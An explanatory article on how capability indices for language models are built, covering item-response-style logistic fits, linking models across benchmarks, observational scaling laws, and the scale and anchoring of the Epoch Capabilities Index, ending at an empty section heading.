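# Capability indices for language models fitted across many benchmarks

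## What is a capability index, and what problem does it solve?

A capability index is a scale for comparing language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To build one, researchers collect the scores of many models on many tests and fit a formula to them. The fit gives each model a number for its capability, and most fits also give each test a difficulty on the same scale. Together, these numbers reproduce the scores as closely as the formula allows. The main reason to build an index is that a good fit lets researchers compare two models that were never given the same test.

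A benchmark is a test made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the results. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, has 66 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all 66 tasks three times and reported an average score of 59.1%, which works out to 117 successes in 198 attempts.

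A model's score can depend heavily on the marking rule. Astra scored 68.5% on 657 simulated office workflows with partial credit, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of them. The harness (the software, tools and settings used to run the model) can also change a score.

### Saturation and empty cells

Each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. It becomes saturated once the leading models answer nearly all its questions correctly, because their scores are then too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says this usually takes one to three years, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that it sometimes takes only months. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 1 September 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had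 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and by the end of that month Artificial Analysis had moved to the harder version 4.0. Some benchmarks also contain errors, so the highest score a model can achieve in practice may be below 100%.

Scores also bunch at the bottom. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

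The score matrix is a table of all the scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of its cells are empty. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 cells (about 19%), even after they excluded every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

Some scores are missing because evaluators learn little from running a new model on a test it will ace, or an old model on a test where it will score zero. Evaluators, including Epoch AI, also favour the newest and strongest models, which makes Epoch AI's coverage of smaller models spottier. Tests can also be expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026) spent about $2,200 running Claude Fable 5 once through Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. And when a company withdraws an old model, outsiders can no longer run the tests it is missing.

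Two models released years apart have often not been tested on the same benchmark. If one scores 60% on a benchmark from 2022 and the other scores 60% on a benchmark from 2026, we can't tell from those scores alone how far apart the models are.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

Schools and examination boards had this problem first. Two students who sit different exams can get the same mark but have very different abilities. Psychometricians developed item response theory (IRT) to deal with this. IRT uses the test-takers' answers to estimate their abilities and the difficulties of the questions ("items") together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names IRT as one of the two foundations of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both that index and the fit by Ho and colleagues on which it builds treat a whole benchmark like a single exam question.

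The basic formula has three ingredients:

score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Ho and colleagues start by assuming that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with capability over the range where a benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for it. The score is 0% below that range and 100% above it. Smoothing the two corners of this graph gives the S-shaped curve.

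Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the capability at which the expected score is 50%, because the bracket is then zero and logistic(0) is one half. The slope, which psychometricians call discrimination, sets how fast the expected score rises as capability passes the difficulty. The curve is steep if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to hard.

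Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on its scale. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability. Every benchmark's curve flattens far from its difficulty, so a large change in capability there barely changes the score. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models reach the upper flat part of its curve.

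The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It describes each model by a single number, and it lets the score fall to 0%, even though random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test earns about 25%.

### Linking two models that share no test

Comparing models through other models that took both tests is called linking. A case with three models and two tests shows all the steps.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
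|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | not taken | 50% |

A plain average of whatever each model took is useless here, since it comes to 50% for all three.

If both slopes are 1, inverting the logistic curve converts each score into a gap, which is capability minus difficulty. A score of 50% means a gap of 0, 88% a gap of about +2, and 12% a gap of about −2. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty does not change the expected scores, so we have to choose a zero point. Here we set model A's capability to 0. The easy test then has difficulty 0, because A scores 50% on it. B scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is about 2. B scores 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is about 4. C scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also about 4.

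The fit now predicts scores for the empty cells. A has a gap of −4 on the hard test, so its expected score is about 2%. C has a gap of +4 on the easy test, so its expected score is about 98%.

The table doesn't compare A with C directly, so the claim that C is 4 points better depends entirely on B and on the shape of the curve. If B had scored 5% on the hard test instead of 12%, perhaps because someone ran it with a poor harness, the test's estimated difficulty would rise to 4.9. C's estimated capability would rise with it, even though the scores of A and C hadn't changed. If B's developer had trained it on material much like the easy test, B's 88% on that test would overstate its general capability, and the estimate for C would again be too high.

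The curve matters just as much. If the hard test actually has a slope of 0.5, B's 12% means a gap of −4, so the hard test and C both land at 6, and A's expected score on the hard test rises to about 5%. If the curve is instead the straight line with sharp corners, as steep in the middle as the logistic curve with slope 1, C lands at about 3 and A's expected score is exactly 0%. All three curves reproduce the four observed scores perfectly. With four numbers to estimate (B, C and the two difficulties), four scores are too few to choose between the curves.

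In a real matrix, an odd result for one model does less harm because there are more scores for each parameter and many models link the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, for example, had 1,324 scores to estimate 253 free parameters, or about five scores for each. But more data do not correct an error that many of the linking models share. If developers generally tune their models to the older and better-known tests, the links between old and new benchmarks will all be off in the same direction.

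### Principal components and weighted averages

Principal component analysis is the other common way to compress the matrix. It gives each benchmark a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of scores, called the first principal component, varies as much as possible across models. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, this component captures most of the variation and can serve as a rough measure of overall capability. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, such as a tendency to do better on code than expected from general knowledge scores. Observational scaling laws, which predict performance from the benchmark scores of existing models, start from these components.

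The method does not estimate benchmark difficulties or fit an S-curve, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a shape. However, a component treats a rise from 50% to 60% the same as one from 89% to 99%, and the method can't place a new benchmark on the scale relative to the old ones. The standard version also needs a score for every model on every benchmark, so the analyst must first estimate the missing scores or drop the models and benchmarks that have gaps.

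A weighted average, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is simpler than either method. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, combines nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each of which counts for 25%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weight of every benchmark. In coding, for example, FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% of the total and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10%. The company runs all models under the same conditions, so the index has no missing results to account for and needs no linking model. Anyone with the nine results can check the total by hand.

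An index runs into trouble when one of its benchmarks saturates and has to be removed. Artificial Analysis introduced nine versions of its index in 2026. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough, and replaced several other tests with harder ones. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, for the same reason. The company wrote that it had held back changes until then to keep the index stable. The scores below are the company's own. Those for Fable 5.1 are at the "max" effort setting, and the v5.0 figure comes from the company's page on that model, *Claude Fable 5.1*.

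| Model | v4.0 | v4.1 | v4.1.1 | v4.3 | v5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 62 | 50 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 66 | 53 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 63 | 51 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 61 | 47 | – |

Fable 5's score fell by almost five points in a week in June, when v4.1 replaced v4.0, and by another twelve in September. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Fable 5 on both versions that include the two models, but a reader who compared Fable 5's 64.9 from a June announcement with Fable 5.1's 53 would conclude that Anthropic's newer model was much worse.

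Subtracting a constant does not fix this, because scores change by different amounts for different models. Between v4.1.1 and v4.3, scores fell by 12 points for Fable 5 and Opus 5, 13 for Fable 5.1 and 14 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points on v4.2 and by 6 on v4.3, a few days later. Even the order can change. On v4.1.1, Fable 5.1 scored a point higher at "max" effort than at the next setting down, but on v5.0 it scored a point lower. Some of these differences are only rounding and noise, but a different set of tests with different weights still measures a somewhat different thing.

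Artificial Analysis deals with this by moving its published results to the new version, as it did in August for v4.1.1, a minor update that shifted most models by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores in its current table are therefore comparable with each other but not with scores from other versions, so a long history on this index would require running every old model on every new test.

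A fitted index can keep the retired benchmarks, IFBench and GPQA Diamond, in its matrix. Models evaluated on both old and new benchmarks would still link the two. But this relies on the assumptions shown in the worked example, about the linking models and about the curve.

### Ranking, forecasting and harder tasks

Those assumptions matter least when the index is used to rank models. In the example, A ranks below B, and B below C, under all three curves. A ranking needs enough overlap between models and scores from comparable harnesses, but it can be correct even with considerable error in the distances. It is still unreliable where models are close together. Ho and colleagues found their top ten within about 0.2 units of each other, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart.

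Forecasts of stronger models depend on the distances between models' scores as well as their ranking. Suppose A, B and C came out a year apart. If both tests have a slope of 1, capability rose by 2 points each year, and a linear extrapolation puts the next model at 6. If the hard test has a slope of 0.5, capability rose by 4 points in the second year, twice as much as in the first, and progress seems to be accelerating, though the ranking is the same. A forecaster therefore needs evidence that a point means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom, and that the trend will hold. The natural check is to fit the index to data up to some past date and compare its forecast with the models released since.

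Predicting results on harder tasks also requires evidence of how difficult those tasks are. Suppose the example included a third test, on which A, B and C all score 0%. Its difficulty must be well above 4, but those scores fit a difficulty of 12 about as well as one of 20. A forecaster could correctly predict that a later model will reach 12 on the index and still not know whether it will solve half of that test or none of it.

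## How do observational scaling laws work, and what have they predicted?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The main resource is compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. They usually estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Meta's Llama-2-7B has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

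To fit an ordinary scaling law, researchers train the same design at many sizes and draw a curve through the results, which most groups can't afford to do. Existing open models are hard to use instead because a model family (a set of models that one developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes) typically has only three to five members. Different families also get very different results from the same compute, so they can't simply be pooled. For example, BLOOM, a multilingual model, took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scores 31%, little better than guessing, on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-4B took less than a sixth as much compute and scores 57%.

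In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predicted performance from models' capabilities instead of compute. They extracted these capabilities from the benchmark scores of existing models, so they didn't have to train any themselves.

### The three equations

The method starts from the idea that a short list of capabilities, S, accounts for a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks:

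benchmark score ≈ γ · S

The dot stands for a weighted sum. Each benchmark has its own weights γ, which are the same for all models. Within a family, the capabilities rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

Here every family has its own θ and ν, so BLOOM and Qwen1.5 can lie on different lines. The score on the target task, the one to be predicted, is then a logistic function of the capabilities:

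target score ≈ logistic(β · S + α)

β and α are the same for all families. This is the assumption that lets Ruan and colleagues pool the families. A BLOOM model and a Qwen model with the same S should do equally well on the target task, however much compute each one needed to get there.

If S is a single number, the last equation is the familiar curve with slope β and difficulty −α/β. S is a set of weighted sums of the model's scores, so anyone can calculate it once the weights are known. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, by contrast, capability is an unknown that has to be estimated.

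The compute equation only expresses the results in more intuitive units, and predictions don't need it. The method therefore works for GPT-4, even though OpenAI has not published its training compute. It also means that the method can't predict anything about a model until someone has run the model on the ordinary benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues clarified this in their paper in July 2024, two months after its release.

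### From benchmark scores to Llama-2 compute

The main dataset has 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from 21 families, ranging from 70 million to 180 billion parameters. The eight benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), common sense (ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and pronoun puzzles in several languages (XWinograd).

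This matrix is missing less than 1% of its scores, while that of Ho and colleagues is mostly empty, so linking hardly matters here. Ruan and colleagues first fill the gaps with an average. They then extract the first principal component, replace the filled-in values with the ones that the component implies, and repeat until the values settle.

They then extract three principal components, which together explain about 97% of the variation in scores. The first explains nearly 80% and is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. In a separate set of instruction-tuned models, three components explain about 98.6% of the variation.

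These percentages depend on which models are included. Models ranging from chance-level performance to the best open models of early 2024 will differ mostly in general strength, so a component that tracks general strength will explain most of the variation. The share would probably be lower among models of similar strength.

The compute equation also fit the data fairly well. Within each family, a straight line in log compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component. It fit the other two components less closely.

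Ruan and colleagues then regress the target score on the three components, which gives a weighted sum of capabilities for each model. They fit a line to the Llama-2 models showing how this sum rises with compute. They use the line to convert each model's sum into "Llama-2-equivalent" compute, the amount a Llama-2 model would have needed to reach the same sum.

As an example, we can apply the published formula for GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning. Qwen1.5-4B's benchmark scores give a predicted GSM8K accuracy of 37% and an equivalent compute of about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, five times its actual training compute. BLOOM's scores give a predicted accuracy of 9% and an equivalent compute of about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of its actual training compute.

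The conversion depends on the target task, because each task gives the three components different weights. On three-digit subtraction, the same Qwen model is equivalent to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP of Llama-2 training, half as much as on GSM8K. Llama-2-equivalent compute therefore isn't a fixed property of a model, unlike a score on a one-dimensional index.

### Tests on stronger models

Ruan and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to weaker models and using it to predict the performance of stronger ones. They split the models at the training compute of Llama-2-7B, which left 47 for fitting and 30 for testing. They calculated the principal components and estimated the missing scores using only the weaker models, so that no information about the test models entered the fit.

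Some researchers had argued that certain abilities are "emergent", meaning that they appear suddenly at a certain scale and can't be predicted from smaller models. Ruan and colleagues examined four supposedly emergent tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. Across dozens of models from many families, performance on all four tasks followed a smooth curve. A steep S-curve is easy to mistake for a jump when only five models span several orders of magnitude of compute.

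The fit also predicted where the stronger models' scores would start to rise sharply, even though most of the models it was fitted to scored only a little above chance. Its mean squared error was much lower than that of a fit on training compute, and a fit on model size had a higher error than either. On the two arithmetic tasks, the standard cutoff between weaker and stronger models would have made the test trivial, because many of the weaker models were already close to perfect. Ruan and colleagues therefore lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the predictors.

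The observational law has some advantage over the compute law in predicting a model's score, because it uses that model's own scores on seven or eight other benchmarks, while the compute law uses only its training compute. The result still shows that the relation between ordinary benchmarks and these tasks stays the same as models get stronger, which wasn't obvious beforehand.

**Agents.** AgentBench and AgentBoard test whether a model can act over many steps, such as by using tools or navigating a website. Ruan and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and held out the top-scoring 10% on each benchmark, including GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench. The predictions were close to the held-out models' scores, even though the models used in the fit scored at least 10 points lower. But the dataset has only 27 instruction-tuned models, so each test group had at most three. These results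 are encouraging, but there are too few to estimate how often the method would miss.

Ruan and colleagues found that HumanEval had the most weight in both of these fits, and concluded that programming ability is important for agents. This is plausible, but the weights are weak evidence for it. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd has by far the largest weight, at 34.3, while Winogrande, a similar test in English, has a weight of −8.0. Both test pronoun resolution, which surely doesn't teach models to subtract. When predictors are as strongly correlated as benchmark scores are, a regression can give them odd weights and still predict well.

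In chain-of-thought prompting, a model sees worked examples and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency repeats this several times, five in this case, and takes the most common answer. To predict whether such techniques will still help larger models, Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate curve to GSM8K scores for each prompting method, again with GSM8K removed from the predictors. Their published formulas give the following expected scores.

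| Prompting on GSM8K | At Llama-2-7B's compute | At Llama-2-70B's compute | Llama-2 compute for a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6% | 17% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chain-of-thought | 17% | 61% | 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chain-of-thought with self-consistency | 18% | 66% | 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

Chain-of-thought adds about 10 points at the smaller size and 44 at the larger one, while self-consistency adds only one and five. The predictions for the stronger models were accurate for all three prompting methods, and better than those based on compute or model size. The last column is more speculative. Its figure for answer-only prompting is about 28 times the training compute of the largest Llama-2 model, so nobody can check it against a real Llama-2 model.

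Testing a new technique on 47 models is still a lot of work, so Ruan and colleagues looked for a smaller set that would give similar results. They searched for the combination of model families whose capabilities were best spread out for a regression. Twelve models chosen this way gave nearly the same curves as all 47. Randomly chosen sets did much worse, even with 16 or 20 models.

### The preregistered check, and the misses

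Holdout tests can still overstate a method's accuracy if its designers make choices after seeing the results. Ruan and colleagues used three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. They also tested other choices, including different holdout cutoffs. On the "emergent" tasks, predictions from three components had a lower overall error than predictions from compute or model size in seven of eight setups.

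They also preregistered their predictions in May 2024 by publishing the fitted formulas, with all the coefficients, and promising to test them on future models after four months. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B. The formulas for the "emergent" tasks extrapolated accurately to these models. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because nobody could have tuned the formulas to models that didn't yet exist.

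Several predictions were less good:

- The preregistered curve for GSM8K with answer-only prompting was somewhat off for the new models, although it followed the general trend and still did better than compute.
- On IPA Transliterate, a BIG-bench task about converting text to and from phonetic symbols, the curve didn't match the trend of the stronger models. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of their benchmarks captures the skill involved.
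- When they held out the top 20% of models on AgentBench instead of the top 10%, the predictions were too low.
- On the Persian questions, very few of the weaker models scored above chance, and the confidence intervals were wide.

The failed prediction on phonetic symbols is the most informative of these. The method can only predict skills that vary with the benchmarks in the matrix, so a better regression won't help if a task needs something those benchmarks don't measure.

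All the successful predictions were about stronger models on tasks where at least some of the weaker ones had begun to score above chance. The method requires this because if every model in the fit scores at chance, the regression can't locate the point where scores will start to rise. When Ruan and colleagues extended their work to the harder benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of open models, they chose only tasks on which some existing models had non-trivial scores, which ruled out two of the six benchmarks. For some of the rest, they raised the cutoff between weaker and stronger models so that the fit would include enough models with such scores.

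### Predicting models that nobody has trained

A developer who is deciding whether to train a large model would like a forecast before there are any benchmark scores for it. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, adapted the approach for this purpose. Their method, whose name is short for Skills Scaling Laws, predicts a model's skills from its size and training data:

skill = family efficiency + b₁ log(parameters) + b₂ log(tokens) + b₃ log(parameters) × log(tokens)

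The three b coefficients differ between skills but are the same for every family. One family can start ahead of another, for instance because of better data, but both gain the same amount from the same increase in size and tokens, so one small model is enough to estimate a new family's efficiency. Ruan and colleagues also give each family its own slope, which takes at least two models to estimate. Maia Polo and colleagues also let the expected score level off at the guessing rate instead of at zero.

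Sloth was tested on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families, with one family held out at a time. The fit included only the smallest model from the held-out family and was used to predict the performance of the larger ones. Sloth often did better than the alternatives, which included compute laws and a version of the principal component method that predicts the components from compute. The version with shared skills had errors similar to or lower than those of a version that treated each benchmark separately, and it needed fewer parameters.

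The best fit had three skills, named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, and knowledge on both size and the amount of training data. Instruction tuning raised instruction following in every model family plotted, but it could raise or lower reasoning. The names are less well supported than the predictions, because instruction following merged with the other skills when the model had only two, and it no longer had a clear interpretation when the model had four.

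Sloth can also predict the benefit of letting a model try a problem several times. If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.1 and ten attempts, that is 65%. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated p for each question in a mathematics benchmark from the skills of seven models. Their predicted success rates for three larger models closely matched the real curves. The success rate counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, so in practice someone still has to recognise the right answer.

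Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a full statistical model in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They treat each family's efficiency as a random draw and model the scatter of scores around the curve, which lets them give a prediction interval for an untested language model as well as a best guess. They also prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, if the statistical model is correct.

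In the 2024 law of Ruan and colleagues, the coefficients between capabilities and the target task are common to all model families. Cai and colleagues say the method has a separate coefficient for every pair of family and benchmark, and they blame this for a poor fit and weak predictions. Ruan and colleagues describe the ordinary compute law that way, as the problem they want to avoid. The criticism is fairer for predictions about untrained models, which require the compute equation, with its separate line for each family, but Ruan and colleagues mostly didn't attempt such predictions.

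### Later tests, and reasoning models

Other researchers have since tested the principal component method on new data. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2 and only the first component, which they calculated without the target benchmark. They sorted the models by release date, fitted a curve to the earlier ones and predicted the scores of the next group. Predictions from the component had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for ratings from Chatbot Arena (where people vote between two models' answers), 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for release date.

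Those figures apply only when the newer model's other scores are known. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the first component from the release date, the typical error was 8.2 points for the leading models. This method was still the best of the six they compared, though the result is based on few data points. For their actual forecasts of agent benchmarks, they switched to the Arena ratings because many leading models lacked some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate the component.

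A harder test produced larger errors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted the method to the lowest 80% of scores on each of 19 reasoning tasks and predicted the top 20%. Measured after undoing the logistic curve, the average squared error was 1.47, against 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. An error of this size can mean predicting 50% when the actual score is 77%. Errors varied widely between tasks. The squared error was 0.09 on questions about a table of penguins but 10.1 on questions about the order of events in a person's day, enough to predict 50% when the actual score is 96%. This scale magnifies errors when scores are close to 100%, but the spread suggests that accurate predictions on four or five tasks don't guarantee an accurate prediction on the next.

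Some of the apparent success may also come from models that trained on the tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training on the target task can make scores look more predictable. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for such contamination. To forecast performance, the 2026 paper estimates the highest scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute instead of the average, because models with similar pretraining compute can perform very differently after further training.

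Training done after pretraining has become a bigger problem for the compute equation since 2024. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful attempts. The usual estimate of training compute leaves out both the RL and the compute spent on each answer. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low for this reason. Ruan and colleagues limited their claims to fairly simple prompting and left heavier use of compute at answer time to future work.

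Adding RL compute to the equation may not repair it, because RL compute doesn't raise all scores predictably, even within a single training run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests a law that includes RL compute, using training runs made for the purpose rather than a matrix of existing models. The researchers trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with RL on mathematics, or on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and used them to predict scores up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Mathematics scores followed the predictions, but coding and planning scores did so less reliably. Two formulas, one that levels off and one that rises without limit, were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200 and diverged only afterwards.

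The equation for the target task might still hold if RL raises a model's scores on the ordinary benchmarks and the target task together. This is a guess, because none of these papers repeats the 2024 holdout test with reasoning models in the test group.

The 2024 formulas can't be used for today's models because the benchmarks in the formulas are too easy. GPT-4 already scored 96% on ARC-C and 95% on HellaSwag. A model with perfect scores on all seven benchmarks in the AgentBench formula would get a predicted score of about 62% of the maximum on AgentBench and about 59% on AgentBoard. No improvement in the model could raise the prediction much further. To apply the method to 2026 models, researchers would need harder benchmarks, new components and a new regression.

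## How does the Epoch Capabilities Index compute its scores?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can add benchmarks over time, unlike the 2024 formulas, which use a fixed list. When Epoch AI adds a harder benchmark, it keeps the old ones, leaves cells empty where it has no results, and refits the whole matrix. Each refit jointly estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope.

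Every version of the index uses the same logistic formula, but in November 2026 Epoch AI switched from a least-squares fit to a Bayesian one to estimate the formula's parameters. Neither fit uses a model's release date or training compute, so any steady rise in ECI scores over time comes from the benchmark results, not from an assumption about progress.

### Where the scores come from

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with a consistent setup, and takes the other results from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Ho and colleagues warn that these outside results generally use different harnesses for different models. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and it has added older ones to widen the range of difficulty. Every result must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out ratings with no maximum, such as WebDev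 Arena's.

Developers may publish only the results that make their models look good. The fit can't correct for this, because a withheld score and a test that nobody ran both appear as missing data. Suppose a model scores five points above what its capability implies on half its benchmarks and five points below on the other half. If its developer publishes only the better half, the estimated capability will be too high. Epoch AI's own runs and the independent leaderboards reduce the problem because they report results whether they are good or bad.

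### The first version: least squares

In the first version, Ho and colleagues fitted their 1,324 scores after dropping models that had too few results to overlap well with the rest. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard routine then adjusted all the numbers together to make this total as small as possible:

sum of (actual score − expected score)² + penalty

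The penalty, known as L2 regularization, grows with the squares of the estimated numbers. Ho and colleagues set its strength to 0.1. The penalty helps because the logistic curve never quite reaches 0% or 100%. If a model had a perfect score on every benchmark it took, a higher capability would always fit slightly better, so without a penalty the estimate would keep rising. With one, the routine stops raising the estimate when the fit would improve by less than the penalty would grow. But the penalty also pulls estimates towards zero, most strongly where the scores provide little information.

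The fit takes a few seconds at most. For the error bars, Ho and colleagues measured how far one model's capability had to move from its best value to make the overall fit 5% worse. Short error bars mean that only a narrow range of capabilities fits the scores well. But the 5% threshold is arbitrary, so the error bars don't give a range that has, say, a 90% chance of containing the right value.

### Why the scale needs anchors

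The formula only uses the gap between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Shifting every capability and difficulty by the same amount therefore changes nothing, and neither does stretching the scale. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten makes the gaps ten times larger, but dividing every slope by ten cancels this out. In symbols, for any shift δ and any stretch k other than zero:

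(slope ÷ k) × [(k × capability + δ) − (k × difficulty + δ)] = slope × (capability − difficulty)

The example with three models and two tests can be rewritten this way, using a stretch of 10 and a shift of 130.

| | Original scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 130 |
| Model B | 2 | 150 |
| Model C | 4 | 170 |
| Difficulty of the easy test | 0 | 130 |
| Difficulty of the hard test | 4 | 170 |
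| Slope of both tests | 1 | 0.1 |

On the original scale, model B's expected score on the hard test comes from 1 × (2 − 4) = −2. On the new scale, it comes from 0.1 × (150 − 170) = −2. Both give 12%, and the two scales also agree on every other cell. More benchmark results wouldn't help us choose between the scales, because both always give the same expected scores.

The stretch can even be negative, which makes every slope negative and gives the weakest language model the highest number without changing the predictions. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable. The L2 penalty favours scales with small numbers, but this has nothing to do with how good the language models are.

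The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set them using one benchmark, Winogrande. They fix its slope at 1, then shift all the capabilities and difficulties so that its difficulty is 0. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65.

The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Two fixed points are enough to settle both the zero and the unit, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once did for the Celsius scale. The conversion is:

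ECI = 130 + 20 × (model − Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (GPT-5 − Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Each name stands for that model's capability on the original scale. Ho and colleagues put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one unit on their scale equals about 24 ECI points. Their values for OpenAI's o1 (2.28) and o3 (2.51) convert to 141.2 and 146.7. A table that Epoch AI published in September 2026, before it changed the method, lists o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. The converted scores are close to the published ones, although the two fits used different data.

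The values 130 and 150 are arbitrary, and Epoch AI says it may revisit these calibration points as it adds models and benchmarks. The scale has no maximum.

### What a point is worth

An ECI score means nothing on its own, but differences between scores do have a meaning. It is easiest to see in terms of odds, the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100%. A score of 80% has odds of 80/20, or 4. Rearranging the logistic formula gives:

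odds = exp(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Ten more points of capability therefore multiply the odds by exp(10 × slope), whatever the model's starting capability. Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so ten points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

The ECI is linear in the sense that, according to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Benchmark scores can rise by very different amounts over those two ranges. The expected score on ARC-AGI goes from 0.007% to 0.06% between 100 and 110, and from about 25% to 72% between 140 and 150. The two ECI gains are equally impressive only if the logistic curve is right, including where it is nearly flat.

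The odds also show how many points a model needs to get from 20% to 80%. These scores have odds of 1/4 and 4. Taking logarithms, the model has to go from ln 4 ÷ slope below the benchmark's difficulty to ln 4 ÷ slope above it. The distance is:

2 × ln 4 ÷ slope ≈ 2.77 ÷ slope

For WeirdML this gives 2.77 ÷ 0.08, or about 35 points, from 128 to 163. For ARC-AGI it gives 2.77 ÷ 0.21, or about 13 points, from 139 to 152. A model at 174, the record in early November 2026, is above both ranges, with expected scores of 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI.

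Epoch AI also relates the index to the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five extra points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues' formula gives a similar figure of about 4.5 ECI points, or 0.19 of their own units, per doubling. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models they had both numbers for, and it explained 85% of the variation. This relationship makes a gain in ECI easier to picture, but it is a correlation among past models, and Epoch AI doesn't use it to compute the index.

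### The switch to a Bayesian fit

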